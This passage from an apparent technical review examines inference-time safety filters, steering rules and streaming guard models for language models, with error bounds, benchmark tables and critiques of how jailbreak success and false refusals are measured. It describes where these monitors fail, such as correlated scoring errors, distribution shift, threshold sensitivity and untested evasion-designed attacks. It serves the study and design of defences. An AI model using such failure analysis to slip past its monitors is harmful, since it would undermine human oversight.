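M₊ is the base model's total probability for tokens whose true value is at the threshold or less than η above it, and M₋ is the total for tokens at most η below it. Tokens further away cannot cross the threshold, so errors in their scores have no effect. In the example, Z is 0.4. With η = 0.15, no token is close enough to cross, so the worst case is 0. With η = 0.30, A can cross, so M₋ is 0.6 and the worst case is 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.6, which equals the jump in the last row of the table.

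For the tilt (Proposition 3.7), the distance is at most

tanh( λη / 2 )

With λ = 2, this bound is 0.15 for the smaller error and 0.29 for the larger one. The movements in the table are smaller, 0.07 and 0.14, because only A's score is wrong there. The bound also covers the case where the scorer overrates A and underrates B and C.

By this measure, the filter is more robust when few tokens have values near the threshold, and the tilt can be more robust when many do. How often real tokens fall near the threshold has to be measured. Errors large enough to matter are not unusual. Einbinder and colleagues trained probes with average calibration errors between 0.13 and 0.20, depending on the dataset and the position in the response, and an error of 0.20 is enough to let A through in the example.

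The choice of λ also affects the comparison. At λ = 10, the tilt gives A a probability of 0.3% when the scores are correct and 6% when A's score is 0.60, which is far better than the filter's 60%. But a strong tilt also reacts to differences that hardly matter for safety. It raises C from 10% to 35%, although C is only slightly safer than B, and an error of 0.15 in either of their scores would change the odds between them by a factor of 4.5. Such errors don't affect the filter's output because both tokens are well above the threshold.

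Einbinder and colleagues also compared the average value of the tokens that each rule picks, because distance from the ideal rule does not directly measure safety. They simulated a vocabulary of 50 tokens, pushed every score towards the threshold by the same amount, and adjusted λ so that the tilt's average estimated value equalled c. The filter did better in all ten configurations. When the scores were wrong by 0.05, the filter's average value was 0.24 higher than the tilt's if the base model favoured two groups of tokens well away from the threshold, but only 0.04 higher if it favoured tokens close to the threshold. In the first case, the filter stayed ahead until the errors reached about 0.32.

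### Noise in the scores of a real filter

The same paper tests robustness on real text by adding random noise to the probe's scores at every decoding step. The noise's standard deviation is f times the ordinary variation of the scores within a response, where f is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2. The paper compares the filter with a method it calls controlled decoding, which draws a sample of tokens and applies the exponential tilt to them. The filter had the higher share of harmless responses in 14 of the 15 settings (five noise levels on each of three datasets). The table shows three of the noise levels, with standard errors.

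| Prompts (harmless without steering) | Rule | No noise | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic data (84%) | Filter | 93.5 ± 1.7% | 92.5 ± 1.9% | 94.5 ± 1.6% |
| | Tilt | 90.5 ± 2.1% | 89.0 ± 2.2% | 89.0 ± 2.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (76%) | Filter | 93.5 ± 1.7% | 85.0 ± 2.5% | 87.5 ± 2.3% |
| | Tilt | 79.5 ± 2.9% | 82.5 ± 2.7% | 79.5 ± 2.9% |
| BeaverTails (86%) | Filter | 92.5 ± 1.9% | 89.0 ± 2.2% | 89.5 ± 2.2% |
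| | Tilt | 88.5 ± 2.3% | 90.0 ± 2.1% | 87.0 ± 2.4% |

The count of 14 out of 15 overstates the evidence for the filter's robustness, because the filter was already ahead on all three datasets before any noise was added. Between no noise and f = 2, the filter lost six points on PKU-SafeRLHF while the tilt lost none, and it lost three points on BeaverTails while the tilt lost one and a half. The filter held up better only on the Anthropic data, and several of these changes are within the margin of error. The experiment supports the claim that the filter remains useful with a noisy scorer, but it does not show that noise harms the filter less than it harms the tilt.

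The tilt was also very weak. Einbinder and colleagues set λ = 0.2 so that both rules aimed at a similar estimated value. Since scores run from 0 to 1, this tilt can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. In the three-token example, it would lower A's probability only from 60% to 57%. The paper's main comparison went up to λ = 10, and a stronger tilt might have started from a higher level and reacted differently to noise.

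The Llama model that labelled the probe's training data also graded both rules, so any labelling mistakes the probe learned from it will not show up in the harmlessness rates.

### Why shift is harder than noise

Independent random noise is a mild test because its errors tend to cancel out over a response. Errors from distribution shift often have a common cause, such as an unfamiliar language or topic, so they push many scores in the same direction.

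Suppose a harmful response requires five token choices in a row like A, and the scorer overrates A enough to let it pass in 30% of cases. When A passes, the model chooses it with probability 0.6. If the five scoring errors are independent, the model chooses A with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 at each step, and the harmful response appears in about 2 of 10,000 attempts. If one misreading of the prompt causes all five errors, they occur together in 30% of attempts, and the harmful response appears in about 233 of 10,000. The scorer's error rate on single tokens is the same in both cases, but the filter fails more than a hundred times as often in the second.

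The tilt handles errors that affect all the candidates at one step better than the filter does. Suppose unfamiliar prompts move every score halfway towards 1, so that A, B and C score 0.65, 0.95 and 0.975. The filter passes every candidate, and A's probability returns to 60%. If the prompts instead cut every score in half, to 0.15, 0.45 and 0.475, the filter rejects every candidate and falls back on the one with the highest score. C will be among the 40 candidates 98.5% of the time, so the filter will nearly always write a word that the base model would have chosen one time in ten. The result is safe here, but a response full of such substitutions would read badly. Both errors halve the differences between the scores, so the tilt with λ = 2 gives A 44.8% in either case. Its effect is weaker than with the correct scores, but it still makes A less likely and still takes the base model's probabilities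 into account.

In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, the filter's lead depended on the type of error. With errors of up to 0.20 and most tokens well away from the threshold, the lead was 0.25 under random errors and 0.19 when every error pushed a score towards the threshold. They conclude that the second kind is adversarial and unlike typical estimation error. Distribution shift probably falls somewhere between the two. None of their experiments applies the same error to every token in a response, which would more closely imitate a new language or a new base model.

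### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-K also favors candidates whose scores are too high, even when the scorer is right on average. If every candidate has a true value of 0.7 and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will average about 0.80 among 4 candidates and about 0.91 among 32. This overestimate is harmless when the candidates are equally safe, but it does harm when the scorer is less reliable on some candidates than on others.

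Choosing the block of text with the highest score tends to favor text that the scorer scores least accurately. For example, suppose that 31 blocks resemble the training data, each with a true value of 0.7 and a scoring error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Another block is unusual, with a true value of 0.4 and a scoring error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the standard deviation were 0.05 for every block, the scorer would almost never rank the unusual block highest, but here it does so about 9% of the time.

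There is little direct evidence for this in language models. The closest is an experiment on response length by Mudgal and colleagues. Both of their scorers did well when used to steer single tokens with the tilt, but the noisier one, CD-FUDGE, did much worse than CD-Q when used to choose between blocks. They suspect the noise was the reason, but they did not test this by adding noise to CD-Q.

Value-filtered decoding is less exposed to scoring errors because it accepts the first candidate above the threshold rather than the highest-scoring one. This protection fails when every candidate is bad. If 40 bad candidates each had an independent 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, at least one would pass in about a third of cases. If none passes, the method falls back to best-of-40 selection.

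### Shift that the filter causes

Each intervention also changes the text that the scorer evaluates next. In value-filtered decoding, renormalising the probabilities of the passing tokens makes each of them 1/Z times as likely as before, which is 2.5 times in the three-token example. After five such steps, filtered decoding produces the resulting prefix about 98 times as often as the base model would. If such prefixes make up 1% of the prefixes that filtered decoding produces, they would make up only about 0.01% of a training set drawn from the base model.

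Stronger steering moves the text further. Mudgal and colleagues measure the movement by KL divergence, which is zero when the steered and unsteered distributions are identical. For blockwise best-of-K they use an upper bound:

KL ≤ (number of blocks) × ( log K − (K − 1)/K )

With 4 candidates per block, a four-block response can reach a KL divergence of 2.5 from the base model, and with 32 candidates it can reach 10. Mudgal and colleagues compared only values below 10 because steered models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. More candidates give the filter more chances to find a safe continuation, but they also make it more likely to choose one because of a scoring error and take the text further from the scorer's training data.

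This can create a feedback loop in which a wrong score leads to an unusual word, which makes the next score less reliable, and so on. With exact values the loop could not start, because value-filtered decoding would never lower the chance of a safe ending. Einbinder and colleagues print three examples, produced with estimated values, in which the base model's response was safe and the filtered one was unsafe. In all three, the filtered response contains a warning and then supplies some of what the user asked for. Einbinder and colleagues chose the examples themselves, so they don't show how often this happens. The examples also don't prove that unfamiliar prefixes caused the unsafe responses, because a prefix with a value of 0.9 still leads to an unsafe ending one time in ten.

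The evidence that retraining on steered text helps comes from *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, discussed earlier, and concerns tasks other than safety. The direct test for a safety filter would be to collect prefixes written under the filter, let the base model finish each one several times, and compare the completions with the filter's scores. Einbinder and colleagues report their probes' accuracy at different points in a response, but not separately for prefixes the filter has altered. The same problem applies to rules that rewind and rewrite part of a response.

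### Comparing a safety-tuned model with a plain one

Some steering rules do without a value estimate. They run two models, one of them tuned for safety, and treat the difference between their predictions as the score. DExperts did this with toxic and non-toxic text in 2021. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, apply the idea to refusals. They take a small model with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tune a copy of it to refuse harmful requests, and use the pair to steer a much larger model:

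q(z) ∝ π(z) × ( p_safe(z) / p_plain(z) )^α_t

α_t = 10 × ( 1 − exp(−10 d_t) ) × exp( −0.05 (t − 1) )

The first line is an exponential tilt with the logarithm of the ratio in place of the value. The exponent α_t sets the tilt's strength at token t and depends on d_t, the total difference between the small models' probabilities for a fixed list of words, most of which are typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". If the small models assign these words the same probabilities, the larger model generates text as usual. If d_t is 0.1 at the first token, α_t is 6.3, and a word twice as probable under the safe copy as under the plain one becomes about 80 times as likely relative to a word equally probable under both.

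The last factor makes the steering strength fade to at most 5% of its initial maximum by token 61. This suits models whose first few words determine whether they refuse, but it gives little protection against a response that begins harmlessly and becomes harmful in its third paragraph.

The fine-tuning used only 36 harmful and 18 harmless prompts, so nearly all the test prompts were unlike the training data. Wang and colleagues tested seven main sets and three further sets of attack prompts, which are written to get past a model's safety training, and measured how often they succeeded. The table compares the average over the main sets with the result on the further set where the method did worst, a public collection of attack prompts. All the target models except Qwen2-7B were versions whose safety training others had removed or weakened.

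| Target model | Main sets, without and with steering | Worst further set, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68%, 1% | 85%, 28% |
| Qwen2-72B | 88%, 8% | 93%, 40% |
| Llama3-8B | 63%, 3% | 86%, 33% |
| Llama3-70B | 90%, 12% | 97%, 44% |

On the other two new sets, success rates with steering were 7% or lower. The near-zero average over seven sets therefore predicted the results fairly well on two new sets but very poorly on the third. Wang and colleagues list the likely cause among their limitations. If the small safe model does not recognise a request as harmful, its predictions stay close to the plain model's, so the steering has little effect, and nothing in the output would show that it had failed.

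These rates also depend on a crude test. A program searched the first 32 tokens of each response for refusal phrases and counted every response without one as a successful attack. It would count a response as safe if it began with a refusal and then complied, and as a successful attack if it was confused but harmless. Because the method makes refusal words more likely near the start of a response, the test may overstate how well the method works.

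Wang and colleagues also used small Llama models to steer the Qwen models. Attack success ranged from 0% to 9% for the 7-billion-parameter target and from 0% to 14% for the 72-billion-parameter one, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a filter while replacing the base model. They also found a failure, which they describe as uncommon, that is specific to pairing models from different families. If the small model and the target tend to word refusals differently, the steering can lower the probability of both wordings, so that an unsafe opening ranks higher.

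Performance on ordinary questions fell only slightly on Qwen2-7B, from 57.5% to 56.8% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It fell more on Llama3-8B, from 51.9% to 43.2%. The two small models evidently disagree on some harmless questions too.

Related methods obtain the comparison differently. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a rule that switches between steering for usefulness and steering for safety based on how often a small safe model's proposed tokens match those of the combined system. Zhang, Zhao and Shi (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, run one model under two opposite system prompts, one tuned to encourage safe text and the other harmful text. Using one model should avoid the clash between model families, but the prompts are tuned on a small dataset, so their coverage may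 be too narrow.

### Accumulating risk over a response

A token such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program can produce one alarming score in an otherwise harmless response. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, describe a method called SEAT that averages risk over time. It writes four versions of the response in parallel. At each step a reward model gives every likely token a safety score s(z) between 0 and 1, and SEAT computes

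U_t = Σ_z π(z) × (1 − s(z))

R_t = 0.8 × R_{t−1} + 0.2 × U_t

U_t is the risk at the current step, and R_t is a running average that starts at zero. U_t is 0.455 for tokens A, B and C when their safety scores equal their true values. SEAT converts R_t into an overall safety score, which also reflects how each version compares with the other three. SEAT has a gate that triggers a refusal if all four versions score below 0.75. Otherwise, its steering rule continues each version with the highest-scoring of its likely tokens, and the user gets the safest version at the end.

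The averaging works well against isolated errors. If the risk has been steady at 0.1 and jumps to 0.9 for one token, R_t rises only to 0.26 and then declines. If the risk stays at 0.9, R_t reaches 0.64 after five tokens and 0.81 after ten. In the long run, the averaging cuts the typical size of independent errors to a third, as a plain average over nine tokens would. It does not reduce an error that affects the whole response.

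Tan and colleagues prove that averaging risk across steps gives a tighter bound on missed attacks at the same rate of false refusals. The proof assumes that, at every step, the expected risk is above one fixed level for harmful prompts and below a lower one for harmless prompts. In their data, the average risk was 0.72 for 200 harmful prompts and 0.43 for 200 harmless ones that sounded harmful. Single steps violated the expected order 37% of the time, compared with 10% for the running average. A distribution shift can break the assumption by bringing the two levels together, and averaging cannot restore the gap.

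With SEAT, attacks from four sets succeeded against Vicuna, an open chat model, 0% to 6% of the time. The model wrongly refused 3% and 9% of the prompts in two sets of harmless questions that sound harmful. Most of the protection seems to come from the refusals. When Tan and colleagues removed the absolute part of the risk score, the method could no longer refuse, and attacks succeeded 64% to 82% of the time even though it still picked high-scoring tokens. Best-of-K selection of whole responses with the same reward model did no better. On one attack set, choosing among four candidates lowered the success rate only from 100% to 90%.

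Other ablations are harder to interpret. Removing the comparison between the four versions raised false refusals from 3% to 41% on one set and from 9% to 65% on the other. But this change also lowers the typical safety score while the threshold stays at 0.75, so the unadjusted threshold may account for some of the additional refusals.

Llama Guard, a 1-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, judged whether each attack had succeeded. SEAT's reward model was fine-tuned from a model of the same kind, so the two probably miss some of the same unsafe responses, which would make successful attacks seem rarer than they are. A second judge from a different model family, Qwen3, also rated the responses as very safe, which makes a large undetected error less likely.

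Tan and colleagues then tried two sets of prompts they had not used before and left every setting except the threshold at its default.

| Threshold | Successful attacks (100 new attack prompts) | False refusals (300 new harmless prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 29% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.75 (default) | 5% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 38% |

The default threshold worked well on the new prompts, but small changes to it had large effects. Lowering it by 0.05 tripled the successful attacks, and raising it by the same amount quadrupled the false refusals. A distribution shift that moved all the safety scores by 0.05 would have the same effect as moving the threshold, and the running average would not prevent it. Results also varied with the base model. On harmful requests with no attack, SEAT reduced unsafe responses from 93% to 23% for the Dolphin model and from 32% to 3%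 for Guanaco.

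## Gates that stop a response while it is being written

A gate does not choose words, so it avoids most of the distribution shift that steering causes. But it checks the same response many times, and each check could wrongly stop a harmless response. Checking less often reduces that risk but lets more harmful text through before the gate acts.

### When to check

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a choice of schedule, meaning the positions in the response at which the guard model runs. The guard can check a 160-token response after every token, only at the end, or something in between. Their gate, SentGuard, checks after every sentence, but its "sentences" also end at commas, so they average only about 10 tokens.

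To estimate the delay, Yu and colleagues replayed stored responses averaging 160 tokens, or 16 of these chunks, with a guard that took 36 milliseconds (ms) per check. Checking only the finished response added 36 ms, while pausing the base model to check every chunk added 16 × 36 = 576 ms. SentGuard avoids most of this delay by checking one chunk while the base model writes the next, and it shows a chunk only after the chunk has passed. At speeds up to 160 tokens per second, the base model takes at least 62.5 ms to write a 10-token chunk. Each check therefore finishes before the next chunk is ready, and only the last check adds delay, again 36 ms. At 320 tokens per second, chunks arrive faster than the guard can check them, and the delay rises to about 100 ms.

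The schedule of checks depends on punctuation, so it is sensitive to changes in the text. The rule splits text at English and Chinese commas, full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and does not treat code, web addresses or decimal numbers differently. In code, it would often split an expression in the middle. In Thai, which rarely uses full stops, checks could be far apart, and the user would see no new text between them.

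Checking every token takes less computation if the guard can reuse its earlier work. A guard model built for finished text has to reprocess the whole response so far at each check. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated this by resubmitting the growing response every 32 tokens. A response of 1,024 tokens then needs 32 checks, which process 16,896 tokens in total. Their gate, Qwen3Guard-Stream, processes each token once, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response. Kavumba and colleagues timed StreamGuard, the forecasting guard from the earlier comparison of Llama and Qwen continuations. Its 8-billion-parameter version took 9.5 ms per token, just under the 9.8 ms that Llama 3 8B took to generate one. Token-level checks can therefore keep pace with generation, but a guard as large as the base model roughly doubles the computation.

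Stopping unsafe responses early offsets some of that overhead. On five test sets, SentGuard flagged unsafe responses after 5% to 27% of their text, on average, which saved 64 to 451 tokens.

### How false alarms add up

If each check on a harmless response has a chance p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a scorer has a 0.01% false alarm rate per token and its checks are independent, the chance of at least one false intervention is 1% for a response of 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and 39% for 5,000. A developer who switches to a model that writes longer answers could therefore get many more false interventions, even if the scorer's accuracy on each token stays the same. Keeping the chance at 1% for a 1,000-token response would require a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 per token.

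Real checks are far from independent, because the prefix at token 500 shares 499 tokens with the prefix before it. A scorer that wrongly flags a chemistry lesson at one token will probably flag it at the next. Suppose that false alarms still affect 0.01% of tokens but come in runs of 20. A response of 1,000 tokens then has only about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. If every false alarm lasted for the whole response, the chance would be 0.01%. The rate per token is therefore a poor predictor of how many harmless responses the gate will stop.

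Correlation between errors also weakens the usual remedy, which is to stop a response only after two flagged tokens in a row, as Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard do. If errors were independent, this rule would cut the 9.5% to about 0.001%, but it would make almost no difference to errors that come in runs of 20. The rule removes isolated errors, as does the smoothing of probe scores in Claude's classifiers. It also lets the user see the first of the two tokens unless the software holds some text back.

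False alarms per response have to be measured directly. Yu and colleagues do this by counting a safe response as a false positive if the guard flags any of its prefixes. By this measure, WildGuard-7B, a guard model for finished text, flagged 45% of the safe responses in StreamSafe, their dataset of ordinary answers and responses with visible reasoning. On the finished responses, its F1 score was 95.4%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe. Given that score and the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the test set, WildGuard-7B must have flagged at most about 8% of the safe responses when they were finished.

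Repeated checks are probably not the only reason for the increase from 8% to 45%, because partial responses also differ from the whole responses the guard was trained on. SentGuard, which was trained on partial responses from the same dataset, flagged about 5%.

### What each gate learns to detect

In the earlier example of a message meant to frighten a former partner, the response might begin "Here is a message that will". This contains no threat yet, so a gate trained to detect harm already in the text should let the response continue. A gate trained to forecast harm should stop it, because most responses that begin this way end in a threat.

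Qwen3Guard-Stream is meant to detect harm that has already appeared. Zhao and colleagues had labels only for whole responses, so they needed to find the token at which each unsafe response became unsafe. They had several language models continue the response from every prefix, and a guard model for finished text judged the results. A token qualified if at least 85% of the continuations from that point were unsafe or "controversial", a label for content that some safety policies allow. This test alone would have marked some harmless openings, because language models sometimes continue harmless text in a harmful way. A large Qwen model therefore also had to judge the prefix unsafe without guessing what came next. Tokens before the first one to pass both tests are labelled safe, and that token and all later ones take the label of the whole response.

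StreamGuard instead learns to forecast how unsafe the rest of a response will be. For each training prefix, four models from the Llama and Qwen families each wrote four continuations, and a Qwen3Guard model scored all 16. The training target is the average score, which is one minus the value of the prefix, except that the continuations come from these four models rather than the base model. If 4 of the 16 continuations are clearly unsafe and the others clearly safe, the target is 0.25, whereas the boundary method would label the prefix safe. The gate stops the response after two consecutive scores above 0.5. StreamGuard probably inherits some of the Qwen3Guard model's mistakes.

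SentGuard judges whether a prefix that ends at a sentence boundary is unsafe so far. For each unsafe response in StreamSafe, an annotation marks the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. Yu and colleagues cut each of these responses at several boundaries to make prefixes. They labelled prefixes ending before the marked sentence as safe, and they labelled the full response and prefixes ending within three chunks after the transition to unsafe content as unsafe. They then trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to classify each prefix as "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". In the strict setting, a single "uncertain" is enough to stop the response.

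When the model trained only on full responses, it caught 61% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest, a public test set, within the first two chunks. Adding these partial responses to the training data raised that to 89%.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, do without labels for partial text. They start with a guard model for finished text and look for signs of harm in its internal activations. A sparse autoencoder makes these signs easier to find. It is a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature j, Fang and colleagues take its highest activation in every safe and every unsafe example, and compute

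s_j = (mean over unsafe examples − mean over safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

A feature gets a high s_j if it is reliably strong in unsafe examples and weak in safe ones. The gate uses the 32 features with the highest s_j, and the score of token t is

c_t = Σ_j s_j × (activation of feature j at token t)

The gate stops the response the first time c_t exceeds a threshold. The method needs labelled whole responses and a trained sparse autoencoder, although Fang and colleagues call it training-free.

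NExT-Guard's accuracy is hard to judge from the published averages. Its average F1 on three sets of responses was 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best other streaming gate. That lead came entirely from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% and the next best gate scored 63.7%. Qwen3Guard-Stream did better than NExT-Guard on BeaverTails. SafeRLHF scores also vary greatly between studies. WildGuard-7B scored 63% in tests by Fang and colleagues and 92% in tests by Yu and colleagues, so the two teams probably used different samples or labels.

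### Whether the gates stop at the right moment

Zhao and colleagues asked annotators to mark the earliest unsafe sentence in each response, because people seldom agree on the exact token. After dropping responses with inconsistent annotations, they had 813 ordinary responses and 569 that included the model's reasoning. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first alarm fell inside the marked sentence in almost 86% of the ordinary responses. Responses with reasoning were harder for the filter, which detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

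Kavumba and colleagues reused the 813 ordinary responses and counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. They measured false positives on XSTest-Resp, which contains harmless responses that share many words with unsafe ones. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of the two gates, with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe.

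| Gate | On time | Late | Missed | False positives on XSTest-Resp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream at about the same false positive rate, which is decent evidence for forecasting. The comparison between the smaller versions, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, is less clear because StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe responses (4.8% against 6.3%) but had more false positives (6.0% against 4.9%).

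The choice of forecasting target also trades on-time stops against false positives. When Kavumba and colleagues replaced the average of the 16 scores with the highest, on-time stops rose to 95.1% and false positives to 6.8%. With the lowest score, both fell, to 82.5% and 4.1%. Training with fewer labels made little difference, presumably because neighbouring prefixes are so similar. Using only the first prefix and every eighth one after it gave 93.1% on-time stops and 4.6% false positives.

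This test can hardly detect a gate that stops too early. All 813 responses are unsafe, and the marked sentence comes first in 91% of them. A gate that stopped every response at its second token would get a nearly perfect score.

The timing measure for SentGuard has a similar weakness, because it counts chunks from the start of the response rather than from the first harmful words. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two chunks, or about 20 tokens. On WildGuardTest, it flagged 89% within two chunks, compared with 53% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its false positive rate on that test set was only slightly higher, at 4.5% against 4.0%, so it is not faster simply because it flags everything.

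Fang and colleagues tested whether gates stop responses too early. They sampled 300 responses whose unsafe passages were easy to locate, and annotators marked every token with explicitly risky content. Fang and colleagues then plotted the positions of the first marked token and of each gate's stop as fractions of the response's length. NExT-Guard's stops had roughly the same distribution as the first marked tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B, another gate trained on token labels, stopped near the beginning much more often than the first marked tokens appeared there.

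A gate could produce a distribution of stopping points close to the human one even if it stopped too early on half the responses and too late on the other half. The sample also leaves out responses that become harmful gradually, where the right moment to stop is least clear.

### Whether keywords explain the early stops

Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to training on token labels, which they think makes a gate react to isolated alarming words and ignore the context. They show examples in which Qwen3Guard-Stream seems to do this, some with the prompt removed, but they selected the examples themselves.

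Qwen3Guard-Stream does fairly well on XSTest, which is full of harmless text that contains alarming words. If the explanation were right, the model should often flag such text. Its false positive rate in the table is almost identical to StreamGuard's. When Yu and colleagues counted a response as flagged if there was an alarm at any sentence boundary, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 3.8% of the safe XSTest responses, the lowest rate of the eight models they compared. The Qwen3Guard model for finished text flagged 5.2%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 15.2%.

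In those tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream also flagged fewer unsafe responses in the first chunk than the Qwen3Guard model for finished text, which had no token labels. This was true on all five test sets. NExT-Guard is also subject to keyword effects. It selects features by their highest activation on any single token, which Fang and colleagues justify by noting that specific keywords or short phrases often trigger safety risks.

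A difference in definitions could also explain the early stops. The annotators marked explicitly risky content, whereas the model that helped to label Qwen3Guard-Stream's training data may have also treated a sentence agreeing to help with a harmful request as risky. The gate would then stop at the agreement, before the instructions that the annotators would mark.

The XSTest results do not entirely rule out keywords as the cause, because they concern safe responses and the 300 responses were unsafe. Fang and colleagues did not test this directly by replacing the alarming word in an unsafe response with a neutral one and checking whether the gate stops the response at a different point. The early stops in their sample are probably real, but their cause is uncertain.

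### Rewinding instead of stopping

When a gate stops a response for good, a false alarm costs the user the rest of the answer. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) rewinds the response instead. The software holds the newest tokens in a buffer hidden from the user, and a guard model checks the text each time the base model writes another half buffer. If the guard finds harm, the software deletes the buffer, returns the base model to its state before those tokens, and has it rewrite the passage with some form of steering. In the main experiments, the buffer held 40 tokens and the software rewrote a passage at most five times. Each token therefore goes through two checks before the user sees it. If the guard misses harm in both checks, a later rewind cannot undo the user's having seen it.

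Hu and colleagues compared several ways to steer the rewrite. One was contrastive decoding, which subtracts the next-token scores of a model prompted to behave harmfully. In another, which they call introspection, the base model writes a short criticism of its own response to guide the text that follows. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails prompts. Quality is the share of responses that GPT-4o judged better than its own answers.

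| Method | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| Contrastive decoding only after a rewind | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Introspection after a rewind | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Without any intervention, 12.28% of responses were harmful. Restricting the steering to flagged passages evidently preserves most of the quality, and it also improved safety here. With introspection, users waited an average of 57 tokens, 40 for the first buffer and 17 for rewrites. Those 17 tokens amount to about 0.4 rewrites per response, some of which may have been false alarms.

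Repeated rewrites also give harmful text more chances to pass, just as repeated candidates do in value-filtered decoding.

Zhao and colleagues tested the same procedure with Qwen3Guard-Stream as the guard and Qwen3-4B as the base model, on a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts. It raised the share of safe responses from 47.5% to 85.7% as judged by a large Qwen model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% as judged by WildGuard. When the base model reasoned before answering, the shares after intervention were 72.0% and 88.9%, and the average wait rose from 70 to 101 tokens. The procedure worked with a second guard and a second base model, though both base models belong to the Qwen series. The two judges' figures differ by 10 to 17 points, which is a reason not to rely on either alone.

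### Following the base model's hidden states

The gates described so far read text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use the base model's own hidden states, which are its internal activations at each token. They first collect hidden states from harmless and harmful prompts and find the centre and spread of each group in eight of the model's layers. As the model writes, TrajGuard computes for each layer

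risk = distance to the harmless centre − distance to the harmful centre

The distances account for how widely each group spreads in each direction. TrajGuard averages the risk over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, then averages over the layers and smooths the result over time. If the smoothed risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the software pauses and a separate language model reads the prompt and the partial response. That model either stops the response or declares it safe. If it declares the response safe, the software resets the risk and the base model continues. The reset prevents one harmless stretch of text from setting off repeated alarms.

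Liu and colleagues designed the gate this way because the hidden states for attack prompts often begin close to those for harmless prompts, then drift towards those for harmful prompts as the response becomes specific. The drift took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B and almost none in Vicuna-7B. A threshold and smoothing rule that suit one model may therefore react too late on another.

TrajGuard's design includes a distribution shift, because its two reference groups come from prompts but the gate scores responses. Liu and colleagues left harmful responses out of the reference groups because many models refuse to write them. Their plots suggest that comparing responses with prompts still works, at least on the models they studied.

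TrajGuard reports an average defence rate of 95% across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 12 types of attack, using 100 harmful requests. The false positive rate was below 1.5% on 450 harmless prompts, 250 of which were chosen because they sound sensitive. Monitoring took 5.2 ms per token. All 12 attack types are older than TrajGuard, so nobody designed them to evade it. Choosing the eight layers also requires examples of attacks, and the average over all 12 types does not show how the gate handles a type missing from those examples.

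### New tokenizers, prompts and base models

StreamGuard's training targets are attached to pieces of text rather than token numbers, so a guard model with a different tokenizer can use them. Kavumba and colleagues computed the targets with Llama 3's tokenizer and trained Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models on them. The Gemma model with 1 billion parameters missed 3.5% of the 813 unsafe responses, compared with 5.5% for a Llama model of the same size, and had a lower false positive rate (5.2% against 6.3%). However, it stopped late more often, in 4.2% of cases against 1.6%. A Gemma model with 0.3 billion parameters had a false positive rate of 11.6%, so guard size seems to matter more than changing the tokenizer.

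Developers could probably reuse boundary labels across tokenizers too, by converting each boundary from a token number to a position in the text. The practical advantage of StreamGuard's targets may therefore be smaller than Kavumba and colleagues suggest.

The table lists the main tests of each gate on material outside its training data, and what those tests leave open.

| Gate | Tested on | Not covered by these tests |
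|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Public benchmarks in many languages; text from reasoning models | Attacks aimed at the guard itself |
| StreamGuard | HarmBench, SafeRLHF and XSTest, none of them used in training | Separate results by language or attack type |
| SentGuard | BeaverTails, Safe-RLHF, XSTest and WildGuardTest, none of them used in training | Separate results by language or attack type |
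| NExT-Guard | Six benchmark tests, with features from Qwen3Guard and from plain Qwen3-8B | Guard models outside the Qwen series |
| CARE | Two prompt sets, each with one Qwen base model | Base models outside the Qwen series |
| TrajGuard | 12 attack types on four base models | Attacks designed to evade it |

Results on unfamiliar datasets were mixed. StreamGuard had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream on SafeRLHF (69.2% against 64.6%) but a lower one on HarmBench (83.3% against 85.0%). Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that Qwen3Guard-Stream may make more errors on unfamiliar text and in languages with little training data, because it has to classify text before the whole context is available.

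For the four gates that read text, the largest remaining gap in the evidence is how well they work when the base model changes. Their benchmarks contain responses by various writers, but the published results are not broken down by the model that wrote each response.

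## Calibrated scores and the choice of threshold

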